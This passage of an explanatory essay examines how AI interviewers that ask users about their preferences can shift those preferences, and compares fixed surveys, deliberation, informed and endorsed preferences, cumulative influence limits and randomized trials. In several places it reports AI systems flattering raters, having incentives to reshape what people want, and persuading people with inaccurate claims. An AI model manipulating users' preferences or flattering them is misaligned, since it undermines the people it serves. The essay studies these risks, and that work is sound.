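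Carroll and colleagues' examples show that these incentives can exist, but not how common they are. The researchers assume that the system knows how people's preferences will change, which no real interviewer knows. But the flattery seen in systems trained on human ratings fits their account.

### Fixed surveys frame answers too

One reply is that no method of asking is neutral. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients would survive, but not when they read how many would die, although the probabilities were identical. Survey answers also change with the order and wording of the questions. A company can write a self-serving questionnaire without any AI, and all four path questions in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could have appeared in a fixed survey.

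Defenders of fixed surveys can answer that anyone can inspect a fixed survey's wording. A reader of Ruth's ten statements can object that "Delete messages that look unimportant" doesn't say who decides what is important. A critic can give half of a new sample a different wording and measure how much the two halves' answers differ. An adaptive interview is harder to inspect. Even if each person answers only ten yes/no questions, there could be up to 1,023 different questions to check, because each answer can change what is asked next. If a language model writes the questions, nobody can list them in advance.

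This advantage holds mainly over language models that write their own questions, and less over adaptive questions in general. A computerised adaptive test picks items from a published list by a published rule, so a critic can check both. Companies could also publish their interviewers' instructions and transcripts, though a bias that shows up only across thousands of conversations would be hard to spot by reading a few.

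A fixed survey frames its questions the same way for everyone, which helps with comparisons between people but leaves any bias from that framing in the totals. If the wording affects some groups more than others, the comparisons will be wrong too.

### Changes of mind that people welcome

People often welcome a change of mind that follows deliberation, in which they hear reasons from several sides, discuss them and then decide. Treating every change during questioning as a fault would favour interviewers that never make people think. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health programmes deliberately try to shape preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

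Suppose Ruth meets other landlords and some tenants to discuss whether assistants should sort complaints about repairs. A tenant says a system filed his report of a broken boiler under "routine". Another landlord says sorting helped her find urgent messages faster. Ruth arrives in favour of full automation and leaves wanting a person to check every report about heating or gas. She heard both sides, could challenge what people told her and knew the aim was to discuss the issue. An interviewer could have led her to the same view by asking only about disasters, but she would have had less reason to trust that view.

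In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) argues that communities affected by AI need to deliberate to define the norms it should follow. She cites a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose rules for AI differed from those of developers. She also warns that deliberation burdens the affected communities and could widen existing inequalities, because the results depend on the institutions available to support discussion.

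Feeling better informed doesn't by itself show that deliberation went well. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Their suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone other than the participants therefore has to check the facts.

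### Which preference should count?

When an interview changes Ruth's preference, the assistant could follow her original preference, the one she would have if she were well informed, or the one she later endorses.

The main argument for following the first preference is that the system had no part in forming it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. Following her first preference would protect her careful decision from a passing temptation. But the same rule would hold Ruth to her rejection of the daily digest even after she had used it and found it helpful. And if the construction view is right, there may be no first preference to protect, because Ruth had no view about nightly deletion until someone asked.

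An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This explains why the assistant should not act on Ruth's wish for nightly deletion if she wrongly believes she can recover deleted messages. However, nobody can observe such a preference directly. Someone has to choose which facts to give her, and those choices can also frame her answer. Kanwal and Tran propose the more modest requirement that a system should not, on average, increase people's errors about the facts their preferences depend on. This requirement covers factual mistakes but not moral disagreements.

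Judging a preference change by whether the person later endorses it leaves room for people to learn and grow. Kanwal and Tran include this test among their conditions for an acceptable system, requiring that the person not look back at the end of some period and wish that things had gone differently. But a system that can change people's preferences can also change their opinion of the change. Bob, for example, is glad that the system turned him into a believer.

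For this reason, Kanwal and Tran combine endorsement with a limit on influence. They compare a person's expected preferences with the system to those under a baseline, such as a world without it, and add up the gaps over time:

total influence = gap₁ + gap₂ + gap₃ + …

Suppose Ruth's liking for the digest, scored out of 100, would be 40, 55 and 70 over three months with the assistant, but 40, 42 and 44 without it. The gaps are 0, 13 and 26, which total 39. If the limit is 30, the assistant would have influenced her too much, even if she likes the result. The researchers also set a limit on the gap at any one time.

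They don't propose values for these limits, and choosing a baseline already involves a judgement. For a teaching system, they suggest that the right comparison might be a human tutor instead of no teaching. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether any individual's preferences should ultimately determine what an AI does. As Li describes their proposal, AI systems should be more like tools for particular purposes, following norms that suit the setting and take account of everyone affected. An assistant for landlords might then have to pass on every report of a gas leak, whatever Ruth prefers and however an interviewer influenced her. This would protect tenants, who have no say in her settings. But people still have to agree on the norms, and the way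 they are asked about them can influence their answers too.

These positions differ less in practice when a choice is easy to reverse. Ruth can switch the digest off if she dislikes it, so following her latest preference carries little risk. Permanent deletion makes a stronger case for keeping her original limit until she has seen the relevant facts and confirmed the change on another day.

### Checks that researchers could run

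The most direct check is to assign interviewers at random. One group could get an interviewer that begins with risks, another an interviewer that begins with time saved, and a third no interview. Someone else would then ask everyone the same final questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference between them beyond chance would come from the interviewers. None of the studies described here did this with interviewers that were meant to be neutral.

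Such a trial needs to be fairly large. If d is the difference in average answers that researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation between people, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 30, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 565 people per group. Detecting a 14-point effect, like that of the AI persuaders, would take only about 72. Researchers should also compare how spread out the answers are in each group, because an interviewer that pushed people further towards whatever they already thought could leave the average unchanged.

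A delayed retest can show whether a difference lasts. Researchers would ask everyone the same questions again weeks or months later, including the group that wasn't interviewed, since preferences also change for other reasons. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much difference this can make. But a retest can't show whether a change was good. A lasting change may come from learning or from manipulation, and a change can fade because someone forgot a good reason for it.

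To test later endorsement, researchers could show people their earlier and later answers, the questions in between, and ideally any facts the interviewer left out, then ask which answer the system should use. They would also need to compare groups questioned by different interviewers, because people may endorse an answer simply because they gave it. Suppose one interviewer leads people to prefer cautious assistants, another leads similar people to prefer bold ones, and both groups endorse their new preferences. Endorsement then can't show which preference to follow, and the company would need some other reason to choose a default.
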